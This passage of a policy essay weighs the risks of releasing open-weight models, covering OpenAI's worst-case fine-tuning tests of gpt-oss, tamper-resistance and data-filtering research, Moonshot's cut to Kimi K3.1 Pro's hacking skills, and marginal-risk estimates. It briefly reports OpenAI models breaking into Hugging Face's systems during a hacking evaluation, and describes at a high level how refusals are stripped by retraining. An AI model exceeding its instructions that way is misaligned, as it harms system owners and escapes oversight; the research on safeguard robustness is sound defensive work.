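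METR's main remaining complaint was that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for High. OpenAI first replied that it used a "holistic process" that weighed test results, threats and safeguards. When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had set biology thresholds in advance but did not disclose the thresholds or the reasons for them.

This makes the verdict hard to check. For example, OpenAI gives two expert baselines for the multiple-choice biology test. The experts' most common answers score 80%, and an individual who outperforms most other experts scores 63%. Every model OpenAI tested scored between the two. Without the criteria, an outsider can't tell whether such a score counts towards High.

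### Whether a later attacker could do better

The term "worst case" slightly overstates what OpenAI tested. OpenAI measured what its own researchers could do with the methods and data they had in the summer of 2025, but attackers can keep working on the same weights for years. Under OpenAI's own framework, any single round of testing gives a lower bound on what people may eventually get from a model.

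Wallace and colleagues listed several reasons they might have underestimated gpt-oss. Their training data was fairly small and had gaps, and the software that connected the model to its tools was simple. Other researchers had made models better at hacking by dividing the work among several agents. An attacker might also restore some of the biological knowledge that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

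OpenAI had some evidence against that last possibility. It compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, which had similar general ability but had been trained on about twice as much biology-related material. After OpenAI removed both models' refusals, the two did about equally well in biology. This suggests that an attacker would not quickly gain much by adding more biology texts, and that reducing the biology data had done little to make gpt-oss safer.

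The hacking results are also somewhat reassuring, because better hacking data would not fix a model that fails to track time and stops too early. But better surrounding software might help, and people can improve that without changing the weights.

The test also left out attackers with far more money. METR gave the example of a biotechnology start-up that retrains gpt-oss extensively for legitimate research and publishes the result. A less capable attacker could then start from that improved model, and the total effort behind the attack would exceed the budget OpenAI assumed.

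None of this shows that gpt-oss has become dangerous. A limited model may stay limited even when skilled people modify it, and OpenAI tried harder than most attackers could. But its conclusion becomes less certain with time. OpenAI says it will reassess its tests as methods improve, but if the results were bad, it could not recall the copies of gpt-oss that people already have.

### A baseline that moves

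OpenAI gave more weight than in earlier releases to how much gpt-oss would add to what existing models could already do. Relying on such comparisons is risky because small increases can add up. If each new open model scores three points higher on a test of dangerous capabilities than the best one before it, every developer can truthfully say that its own release adds little, but after ten releases the best open model scores 30 points higher.

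OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528. Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out during testing, and OpenAI cited their results as evidence that gpt-oss would not significantly advance open models' biological abilities. This was reasonable, since attackers could download those models too, but it also means that gpt-oss looked like a smaller addition because of what other companies had just released.

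Wallace and colleagues recognised the problem and warned that developers should also consider a model's absolute risk. OpenAI did this by checking gpt-oss against its High capability threshold. In biology, the definition of High compares the help a model gives with the help available from tools in 2021, so the release of newer AI models doesn't make the threshold harder to reach.

A separate clause in the framework allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must confirm that the release has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change, and remain more protective than the other developer. The clause drew criticism when OpenAI published it (Fortune, 2025).

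These conditions make sense for a company that offers a model through an API, because it can relax its monitoring a little and still protect people better than a careless rival does. They are harder to apply to open weights. If a rival has already published a High model, OpenAI could train a similar model to refuse more reliably, but attackers could remove the refusals from both.

### Who judges the test

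OpenAI wanted to release gpt-oss, and it also designed the test, ran it, chose the thresholds and decided whether the model had passed. Its leadership appoints the Safety Advisory Group and can reject the group's advice or decide without it. A board committee can review those decisions, and the board can reverse them.

The outside review was a limited check on this testing. OpenAI accepted only suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days, and did not ask METR whether to release the model. METR's nondisclosure agreement required it to get OpenAI's approval before publishing its account. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a comparison of the draft and published versions of the paper, but said its conclusions had not changed.

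*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online critique, makes the broader objection that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI promises to reduce severe risks sufficiently but doesn't specify how sure it has to be that its safeguards work. For gpt-oss, the uncertainty was about the danger threshold, but the effect is similar. Outsiders can see the evidence and OpenAI's conclusion, but they can't check how OpenAI got from one to the other.

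OpenAI did publish descriptions of the tests, the comparisons and many of the weaknesses, and the machine-learning conference ICLR accepted *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* for its 2026 meeting. Researchers with enough money and skill can also fine-tune gpt-oss themselves to see whether they get further than OpenAI did. But they could do this only after the release, which by then could not be reversed.

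OpenAI has since given outsiders a larger role. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, it announced a pilot in which METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The programme has rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. It could make OpenAI's safety claims easier to trust, though approving the release of weights is not its stated purpose.

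Accounts differ on who does this work inside OpenAI. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI said the team still existed.

### What the rule implies for Astra

OpenAI's strongest models are now much more capable than gpt-oss. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra. It confirmed the rating, its first Critical one, on 1 September and released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later.

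Astra's results were very different from those of gpt-oss. Astra scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In trials led by experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer running it. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to give an ordinary user account full control.

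OpenAI decided that it could release Astra safely as a closed model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes protections that include tests for jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals), stricter refusals for users flagged as high-risk, and monitoring for unauthorised actions by the model. In one set of jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of harmful hacking requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

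OpenAI's announcements about Astra do not discuss publishing its weights, so the following is an inference from OpenAI's rules. OpenAI would not need malicious fine-tuning to test whether Astra could cross the danger line, because it already has. Publishing the weights would remove the monitoring, the account restrictions and the limits on who can use the strongest abilities. Astra would still be trained to refuse, but OpenAI brought refusals close to zero in gpt-oss and gives no reason to think that Astra's would be much harder to remove. OpenAI could hardly claim under its published framework that the remaining safeguards were sufficient.

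An open release would also weaken protection against Astra acting on its own. The worst-case test for gpt-oss covered misuse by people, but OpenAI now also worries about models that exceed their instructions. OpenAI models had earlier broken into Hugging Face's systems during a hacking evaluation. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in tests based on that incident, but OpenAI still added monitoring that can stop Astra. People who ran their own copies would have to provide such monitoring themselves.

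The rating does not rule out publishing Astra's weights later. The Critical level depends partly on how well the world's important systems resist attack, so the same model could become less dangerous as people repair the flaws it can find. Someone might also develop safeguards that users can't remove, or OpenAI could change the rules. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the thresholds.

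The same reasoning applies to less powerful models. OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as High in biology in July 2025, and in February 2026 it released its first model with a High rating in cybersecurity. OpenAI would probably have to keep the weights of both models private as well. A successor to gpt-oss would need to be good enough for people to want it, yet remain below High even after OpenAI had tried to make it as dangerous as possible. Wallace and colleagues expected that to become harder. They wrote that if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open models might reach High, and developers would need new ways to stop people from training them for harmful tasks.

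## Which safeguards survive once anyone can change the model

When a developer publishes a model's weights, only the safeguards inside the weights go with every copy. Developers can filter dangerous material out of the training data, or they can train the finished model to refuse harmful requests and resist retraining. Refusals have proved easy to remove, and most attempts to make them last have failed. Filtering has held up much better against attempts to restore specialised knowledge, but it achieved little when the Chinese company Moonshot AI used it to limit a model's hacking ability.

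### Trained refusals

Developers usually teach a model to refuse near the end of its training, after it has learned most of what it will ever know about viruses or explosives. Refusal training changes what the model does with that knowledge but leaves the knowledge largely in place. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, describes refusal training as a "wrapper" around abilities that the model still has. Removing it takes much less training than teaching the model the subject would.

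Refusal training takes few resources compared with the rest of a model's development, and it probably stops many people who would ask a dangerous question but wouldn't bother to alter a model. Its main drawback for users is that models sometimes refuse harmless requests. It offers almost no protection against someone willing to do a modest amount of retraining.

In *TamperBench*, the most systematic recent measurement, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models. For each combination of model and method, they ran 40 trials to find the settings that did the most damage. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on how fully the model complied and how specific and convincing its answers were. Every model scored above 0.74 after at least one kind of tampering.

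They counted only tampering that lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning by no more than a tenth. Crude retraining can produce a model that agrees to every request but no longer knows enough to be useful, so it looks more dangerous than it is. The 21 models had at most 8 billion weights each, far fewer than the best open models. OpenAI brought gpt-oss-120b's refusals close to zero, which suggests that greater size does little to protect a model from tampering.

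Refusals can also weaken by accident. Hossain and colleagues cite several studies in which fine-tuning on harmless data weakened a model's safeguards. A hospital that fine-tunes an open model on its own medical notes could therefore make the model less cautious, and might not notice unless it tested the refusals again.

Developers could at least measure how dangerous their models are once refusals are removed. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (July 2025) found little public evidence that the leading developers of open-weight models were doing this. OpenAI published its tests of gpt-oss the following month.

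### Training a model to resist retraining

Once a model's weights are public, the developer can't control how people retrain it, so the developer has to build in any protection before release. Researchers have therefore looked for weights that are hard to retrain for harmful purposes but easy to adapt for other work.

One way to try to make safeguards harder to remove is to simulate attacks during training. The developer retrains a copy of the model as an attacker might, checks how harmful the copy has become, and adjusts the original so that the same retraining would achieve less. It repeats this with many simulated attacks, and also trains the model on ordinary tasks so that it stays useful. The aim is for a real attacker to make slow progress, or to ruin the model before getting anything dangerous out of it.

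In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Tamirisa and colleagues used this approach to restrict knowledge useful for making weapons and to make refusals harder to remove. They reported that their method, TAR, was the first to withstand the attacks in their evaluation, and concluded that progress on the problem was "tractable".

TAR did worse when other researchers tested it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that it struggled to resist fine-tuning in re-tests by Qi and colleagues (2024) and Che and colleagues (2025). Models trained with TAR also wrote less fluently and lost some unrelated abilities. It would be hard to persuade developers to use a defence with those side effects, even if it worked, because most people who download a model don't intend to attack it.

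Other defences have also proved weaker in outside tests than their inventors reported. Researchers often measure resistance in training steps, each a small update to the weights after the model processes a batch of examples. A review that Hossain and colleagues cite found that inventors often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps. In tests by other people, the best defences lasted several hundred steps.

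This can happen even when the inventors are careful and honest. They have to choose which attacks to simulate and with what settings, and the model learns to resist those, but an attacker can try others. Hossain and colleagues searched for the most damaging settings because a defence may look strong against one version of an attack and fail against another.

Their 21 models included five versions of Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct with added defences, including TAR. They used the weights that each defence's inventors had published, so poor reimplementation can't explain the results. All five lost their safeguards. However, the benchmark measured refusals, so it did not test TAR's other purpose, which is to restrict knowledge.

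O'Brien and colleagues tested another defence, circuit breaking, against attempts to restore biological knowledge. Circuit breaking trains a model so that harmful text scrambles its internal calculations. It suppressed the knowledge well before any tampering, but soon stopped working when they fine-tuned the model on ordinary text unrelated to biology. An attacker would therefore not have needed dangerous data to defeat it.

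A defence that withstands several hundred training steps does little to hinder an attacker because, as O'Brien and colleagues point out, anyone able to run 100 steps already has the computers, code and skill to run thousands more. A useful defence must require the attacker to obtain something scarcer than computing time.

### Leaving the dangerous text out

If a model's training text leaves out a subject, an attacker has to train the model on that subject from the beginning. *Deep Ignorance*, a paper by researchers from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, tested this idea in biology. The researchers trained several models of the same design from scratch, with 6.9 billion weights each, on 550 billion tokens of text each. They trained one on unfiltered text and others on text with biology related to weapons removed.

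The researchers built the filter with two stages. The first searched the training data for telltale terms, which a language model had listed from 24,453 scientific documents on relevant subjects. This search was fast and took little computing, and more than 90% of the training documents contained too few of the terms to need a second look. In the second stage, a small language model trained on examples labelled by experts identified which of the rest to remove. Running it took less than 1% of the computing used to train the main model.

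The researchers also tried a stricter filter that skipped the second stage and removed every document the word search had flagged. It removed about 8% of documents in the main phase of training and 9% in the final phase. Some of these must have been harmless, since the second stage cleared nearly half of the flagged documents when it was used in the final phase.

They measured the models' knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test on subjects close to biological weapons. Random guessing scores 25% on this test, but always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. They therefore dropped questions that other models could answer without seeing the question, and made a second version in which the model judged each answer without seeing the alternatives. The filtered models did no better than chance on the second version, and did as well as the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge,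 common sense and reading outside biology.

The researchers then fine-tuned the models on the kind of text the filter had removed, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated text didn't bring back the missing knowledge. This is much stronger evidence of durability than anyone has produced for trained refusals.

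Even so, 10,000 steps is a modest attack. Each run took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which many people could afford to rent. O'Brien and colleagues argue that suitable data would be scarcer. They note that WMDP's datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, even though the material is fairly harmless. Someone assembling dangerous texts might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and find experts willing to help.

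That would stop many attackers working alone. It is less of an obstacle if someone else has already collected the data and published a retrained model, as in METR's example of a biotechnology start-up.

OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with o4-mini suggested that filtering was less effective there than in *Deep Ignorance*. But gpt-oss had still trained on about half as much biology-related text as o4-mini, while the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* had trained on very little. A capable model can probably learn most of a subject from half the available text, especially if the other half largely repeats it. A filter may therefore have to remove nearly all the relevant text before it makes much difference.

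### Filtering individual words

Removing nearly all the unwanted material from training data is difficult because some of it appears in documents about other subjects. OpenAI's GPT-2 learned some basic French from phrases quoted in English web pages. Rathi and Radford (2026) give this example in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* to explain why they filtered tokens instead of whole documents. A classifier labels each token in the training text, and the researchers then either keep the unwanted tokens without training the model to predict them or replace them with blanks.

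Their models had at most 1.8 billion weights, too few to show any dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology. The largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing. When they filtered whole documents, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. The filtered models scored around chance on medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in other subjects.

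Filtering also had a larger effect on larger models, which is encouraging because the models that worry people most are hundreds or thousands of times the size of those tested. The 7,000-fold figure compares two ways of training a model from scratch. An attacker starts with a finished model that already understands language and much of science, so the figure does not mean that an attack would need 7,000 times as much computing. When Rathi and Radford tested retraining, they found filtering ten times as robust as a leading method for deleting knowledge from a finished model.

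*DETER* (2026) suppresses a subject during a model's early training to make an attacker's job harder. It then measures how much retraining in that subject the model needs to catch up with one that had no filtering. Labels on training data are often unreliable at the scale of a modern training run, and *DETER* also reports that a method called SGTM can work better than filtering when they are.

Rathi and Radford found that their filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered one did. There had been some reason to fear the opposite, because a model that knows less about a subject might not recognise a dangerous request, and earlier researchers had found something like this with toxic language.

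### Looking up what the model never learned

Filtering training data limits what a model learns in training, but a user can still supply the missing information in a prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions that a language model wrote from the abstracts of biology papers. An expert would know the answers, and someone without training could easily find them in the abstract. The filtered models did well when they were given the abstract. Any model that can search the web could find such papers without the user's help.

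O'Brien and colleagues partly defend filtering by arguing that if a search engine can find the dangerous information, a person could find it without the model, so the model adds little. This is persuasive for a single fact in a readable paper, but less so for a task that requires finding 50 papers, understanding them and working out which ones conflict. A model that did this would be a real help to a novice, even if it had learned none of the biology beforehand.

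Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models made them worse at using dangerous biological information given to them in a prompt, which addressed the main weakness of filtering. But none of the defences held when the researchers both fine-tuned a model and gave it the relevant text, as anyone who downloads the weights can do.

The researchers also tried teaching models false information about biological threats, hoping that an attacker would have to undo it. This was not clearly better than filtering, and it often raised the models' scores on the tests. The researchers suspected that even false biology had made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

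A filtered model's ability to use documents also makes filtering tolerable for legitimate users. A vaccine researcher who downloads one can give it the virology papers it needs. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company running a closed model could reserve a library of sensitive papers for trusted customers. With an open-weight model, nobody can stop an attacker who has the same papers from using them as the researcher does.

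### Moonshot's attempt to remove hacking skills

The largest public test of filtering in an open-weight model came in October 2026, when Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion weights, about 400 times as many as the models in *Deep Ignorance*.

Moonshot noticed that the new model became better at finding and exploiting software flaws as training went on. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that the company traced this to computer security material in some of the general text used in the middle phase of training and in some of the tasks used in reinforcement learning, the later phase in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. Moonshot removed the security material from both phases and kept the general programming tasks.

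It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the software run code of its choosing. Moonshot also tested a version trained without the removal. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported these results:

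| Model | Share of hacking tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |

K3.1 Pro gained about 48 points over K3, and would have gained about 57 without the removal. Moonshot therefore prevented only about a sixth of the improvement, and released a model that could solve four-fifths of the tasks.

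Moonshot said it did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). It had not promised to make the model harmless. Judged by the table, the removal served Moonshot's aim by moving K3.1 Pro from above DeepSeek's open model to below it. But Moonshot designed and ran the test. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), an outside check by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), found that K3.1 Pro performed about as well on three new simulated networks as Anthropic's Mythos 5, a closed model from June 2026. K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to do so.

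### Why the removal did so little

Timing is one likely reason. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3. Moonshot removed security material from the later phases of training, but K3's early training data presumably included a great deal of it, and the new model inherited whatever K3 had learned. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models from scratch, so nothing carried over from an earlier model. *DETER* cites a finding by Rathi and Radford that filtering works less well when it starts later in training.

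A larger problem is that hacking and programming overlap so much. Finding a flaw requires reading code closely and noticing a case the programmer overlooked, and exploiting it involves writing a program, working out why it failed and trying again. Ordinary debugging teaches the same skills, and Moonshot gave the model much more practice at programming while removing material explicitly about security.

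Moonshot's test also supplied much of the information that a filter might have removed. A model given the source code and a hint does not need to have learned about that flaw in training. The biology test was similar when the filtered models could read the abstract, and filtering did little there too. Filtering might have done more on a test of the model's recall of known flaws and techniques.

The scores may also slightly understate the effect. The original model solved about nine tasks in ten, so many of them were probably easy for it, and a loss of skill would show up only on the hard ones. The removal doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, and harder tasks might have shown a wider gap between the two versions.

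Moonshot's figures are not enough to distinguish between these explanations, because the company changed two phases of training at once and the published comparison covers only one benchmark. Moonshot could learn more by training a model from scratch without security material. Few companies would pay for a second training run of that size, but starting with a smaller model would cost less.

The comparison also doesn't show whether the reduction would survive retraining. Other people can train K3.1 Pro on security exercises they collect. Because the model is already good at the work, they could probably recover some of the missing nine and a half points without matching Moonshot's budget.

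Attackers may not have to remove a model's refusals before misusing it. When the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart tested the earlier Kimi K3, its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out simulated attacks, according to NIST, the US standards agency. Much security work is legitimate, and a model often cannot verify whether the person asking owns the system.

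### Knowledge, behaviour and general skill

*Deep Ignorance* offers a hypothesis for why filtering works better on some things than on others. Detailed scientific knowledge comes from a fairly small number of documents, so a developer can find and remove most of them. A tendency to be rude, or to go along with harmful requests, doesn't depend on any particular fact, and a model can pick it up from almost anywhere. Models trained on text with toxic material removed have not reliably resisted attempts to bring the behaviour back. The hypothesis fits the results of O'Brien and colleagues and those of Rathi and Radford.

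Hacking seems to involve both specialised knowledge and general skill. An attacker may need to know an obscure technique for getting past a particular defence, and a filter could plausibly remove that knowledge. Most of the remaining work requires programming ability, persistence and planning. gpt-oss was weak at persistence and planning, which may be why further training on hacking helped it so little. K3.1 Pro had been trained far more on long tasks of every kind.

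Biology also requires some general skills, such as troubleshooting, at which the altered gpt-oss fell short of experts. A future model might reason well enough to diagnose a failed experiment from a description and a few papers, even if its developer had carefully filtered its training data. Filtering would still make that model less dangerous than an unfiltered one, but by less than a test of memorised facts would suggest.

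It is unclear whether filtering will become more or less useful as open models improve. Rathi and Radford's results suggest that it removes stored knowledge more effectively from larger models. But larger models are also better at finding information and reasoning about it, so they depend less on what they have stored. The experiments that trained filtered models from scratch used models with at most 6.9 billion weights, too small to show which effect will be stronger in a model that can carry out a research project.

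For now, developers have a much better case for filtering out biology than for filtering out computer security. Most people who download an open model don't need it to know virology, and the filter costs little to run. Removing most of a model's hacking ability, however, would probably also make it worse at programming. Moonshot has little reason to do that, because it promoted K3.1 Pro largely on its programming, including a score of 65.7% on a test of coding agents where OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 58.2%.

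## How much risk one release adds to models already available

The marginal risk of releasing a model is how much more harm attackers would do if it were released than if it weren't. Kimi K3.1 Pro solved most of Moonshot's hacking tasks, but a person who wanted help with such tasks could instead download DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, which solved slightly more.

### Six steps

In February 2024, 25 researchers from universities, companies and nonprofits proposed a way to assess marginal risk. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, adapted it from threat modelling, which computer security specialists use to work out who might attack a system and how. An assessor considers one kind of misuse at a time and goes through six steps:

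1. **Threat:** who would misuse the model, with what resources, and how.
2. **Existing risk:** how much of this harm people already suffer without open models.
3. **Existing defences:** what already limits the harm, such as spam filters or criminal law.
4. **Added risk:** what evidence there is that open models make the harm worse, given those defences.
5. **Ease of defence:** whether defenders can adapt, perhaps by using the same models.
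6. **Uncertainty:** what the assessment assumes, and what could prove it wrong.

For example, an open model can write phishing emails, but so can people, and email filters try to catch both. If the filters work equally well on both, the model adds little risk, however fluent its emails are.

The assessor also has to choose a baseline for the open release, such as everything attackers can use today, including web search and older models, or the same model behind an API. These baselines can lead to different conclusions, because a model that only matches what paying customers already get adds no new ability, but it may be the first model at that level that nobody can monitor. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that an API is safe, since its safeguards also fail.

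They applied the six steps to seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found six of the assessments incomplete. The studies of phishing, cyberattacks, disinformation and biological weapons gave no evidence of added risk. The biological study, for example, showed that an open language model could provide accurate information about viruses that might cause a pandemic. The same information was on the internet, so this did not prove that the model made an attack more likely.

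Kapoor and colleagues concluded that these studies were insufficient to show an increase in risk, not that they were wrong. The studies also didn't show that the risk was low. When evidence is this thin, much depends on who has the burden of proof. A developer can't undo a release, which is a reason to ask for evidence of safety beforehand. But requiring proof of safety would block nearly every release, including many harmless ones.

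Several of the paper's 25 authors worked for organisations that publish open models, including Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, but an opponent of open release could use its steps just as well. The paper acknowledges that the steps can't settle whether to release a model, because they don't weigh the model's benefits against its risks or cover dangers nobody has thought of. It leaves out scenarios in which AI systems escape human control.

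### A rough calculation

Kapoor and colleagues don't put numbers on marginal risk, but a simple formula shows what such an estimate would need:

**Added harm = (M × A × R × H) − D**

- **M** is the number of months by which attackers get the ability sooner than they otherwise would.
- **A** is the number of attempts they make per month.
- **R** is the rise in their success rate, compared with the best tools they already have.
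- **H** is the average harm from each success.
- **D** is the harm that defenders avert because they have the model too.

The following table applies the formula to two imaginary releases. All the numbers are invented.

| | A model behind existing open models | A model ahead of them |
|---|---|---|
| Months sooner (M) | 1 | 4 |
| Attempts per month (A) | 20 | 200 |
| Rise in success rate (R) | 1 percentage point | 5 percentage points |
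| Harm per success (H) | $1 million | $1 million |
| Harm before counting defenders | $0.2 million | $40 million |
| Harm averted by defenders (D) | $0.1 million | $15 million |
| **Added harm** | **$0.1 million** | **$25 million** |

The weaker model still adds a little harm because it is smaller, so a few attackers who couldn't afford the hardware for a stronger model can run it.

 If every attacker could already run the stronger model, M would be zero, and the release could only help defenders.

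The estimate for the stronger model depends on what other developers do. If a rival would have published an equally good model one month later, attackers gain one month instead of four. The benefit to defenders shrinks in proportion, and the added harm falls from $25 million to about $6 million. A developer deciding whether to publish would therefore have to forecast its rivals' releases, which it can't do reliably.

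The formula is least helpful for rare catastrophes. If there were one attempt a month for four months, the release raised the success rate by one in 10,000, and each success caused $1 trillion of harm, the added harm would be $400 million, far more than in either example above. But no experiment could detect a rise of one in 10,000, so the estimate would be mostly guesswork, and two people using the same formula could disagree about the risk by a factor of a thousand.

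### How far open models trail closed ones

When a company publishes the weights of its best closed model, attackers get that level of capability sooner, because they would otherwise have to wait for open developers to catch up. The time they save is roughly the lag between closed and open models. Researchers usually measure this lag by taking an open model's score and finding out when a closed model first reached it.

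Epoch AI measures the gap between open and closed models with an index that combines many tests. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) uses a different index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, and counts the days between the open and closed releases. Hugging Face's autumn 2026 report uses a composite ranking by AI World, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026). An undated analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, uses 17 tests, eight of them private. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers only hacking. Mozilla estimated the gap from METR's data on how long a task models can complete.

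| Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, as reported by 凤凰网 | General ability, autumn 2026 | 2–5 months |
| Raschka | General ability, 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average from January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | About 4.4 months |
| AISI | Hacking, models up to June 2026 | 4–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4–6 months |
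| *How far behind are open models?* | Private tests | 8–10 months |

How far open models lag behind depends on the ability being measured. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a gap of six to seven months in hacking and about seven months on a test of following furniture assembly from photographs, compared with an average of four months for general ability. An attacker cares about one ability at a time, so the general figure may understate how far behind an open model is at the attacker's task.

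Open models also look better on public tests than on private ones. This may be because public questions end up in training data, or because developers tune their models to do well on them. If so, private tests are the better guide to what a model can do on new problems.

The gap also depends on when it is measured. Raschka found that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December, because 29 days had passed without a better open model. The gap grows between open releases and shrinks when a new one arrives, so a figure from release day will usually be lower than an average.

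All these measures compare publicly available models. As Raschka points out, companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. This makes little difference to outside attackers, who can't use those models unless they steal them, but it matters more to defenders. In 2023 Altman called the lead of closed models useful for safety, and AISI likewise describes the gap as time for defenders to prepare. If a company shares an unreleased model with defenders, they get more time than these measures show.

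Price can change the risk even when ability does not. 凤凰网 reports that GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, has a list price of $4.40 per million output tokens, compared with $50 for Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5. An attacker with a fixed budget could make about eleven times as many attempts with GLM-5.2, if each attempt needed the same number of output tokens.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, in July 2026. NeuronFeed, a site that summarised Mozilla's research, reported that K3 ranked fourth on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, with 57 points to the leader's 61. By Raschka's measure, K3 was 95 days behind the closed frontier when its weights came out, compared with 130 days for DeepSeek's R1, which caused a stir in January 2025.

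K3 was therefore close to the best models anyone could buy. The risk its release added also depends on how soon attackers would have had something similar anyway. Lambert's timeline of important open releases lists Z.ai's GLM-5.3 in August, one month after K3. Both models solved 69% of the tasks on DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, according to 凤凰网.

On that evidence, K3's release let people download a model this capable about a month sooner than they otherwise could have. This is a rough estimate from a single test, and the two models may differ more on other tasks. It also assumes that Z.ai would have made the same decision if Moonshot had kept K3 closed, which may not be true.

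Few attackers could run K3 themselves, because its weights would take up about 1,400 gigabytes even at four bits each, more than twenty times the size of gpt-oss-120b. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) argues that the risk from the largest open models therefore comes mainly from well-resourced attackers. Attackers with fewer resources could rent K3 from a hosting company, but the company could watch for misuse and close their accounts.

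The hardware needed to run a model is only a temporary obstacle. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models a year or less after those models came out.

### Experiments with novices in biology

Researchers estimate R, the rise in success rate, for biological weapons through experiments with volunteers, since they can't wait for attacks and count them. They give the volunteers harmless or partial versions of the work and compare those who have a language model with those who have only the internet.

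Kapoor and colleagues cited two such studies from early 2024, neither of which found a significant benefit. OpenAI ran one of them with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Some people in each group could use GPT-4 and the internet, while the rest had only the internet, and their answers were scored for accuracy out of ten. Average scores were higher with GPT-4, by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, but both differences could have been due to chance. A trial of this size can easily miss a moderate effect, and GPT-4 is now far behind the best open models.

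*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a later trial of practical skill, in which 153 novices worked in a real laboratory in the summer of 2025. Of those with language models, 5.2% completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet, a difference that was not statistically significant. The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks. The researchers estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but their data were compatible with anything from a moderate decrease in the chance of success to more than a doubling.

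Language models helped novices much more with work done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with language models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and outscored experts on three of the four question sets that had expert scores.

These results suggest that models help novices with knowledge and analysis far more than with laboratory work. OpenAI's altered gpt-oss showed a similar pattern. Kapoor and colleagues had already suggested that information might not be the main barrier to an attack. If that is right, society can still defend itself at later stages. Tse and colleagues give the example of requiring DNA manufacturers to check their customers' orders.

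None of these experiments isolates the effect of publishing weights, because they compare a model with the internet, not an open model with a closed one. Their results also go out of date quickly. On Epoch AI's index, the open model Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, slightly above the 150.0 of GPT-5, which OpenAI released the previous August. Anyone can now download models about as capable as the ones novices used in the summer of 2025, and probably more capable. The laboratory result is reassuring about those older models, but it provides little evidence about what a novice could do with K3.1 Pro.

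### Sexual images of real people and children

The best-documented harms from open models come from people using them to make sexual images of real people without their consent and images of child sexual abuse.

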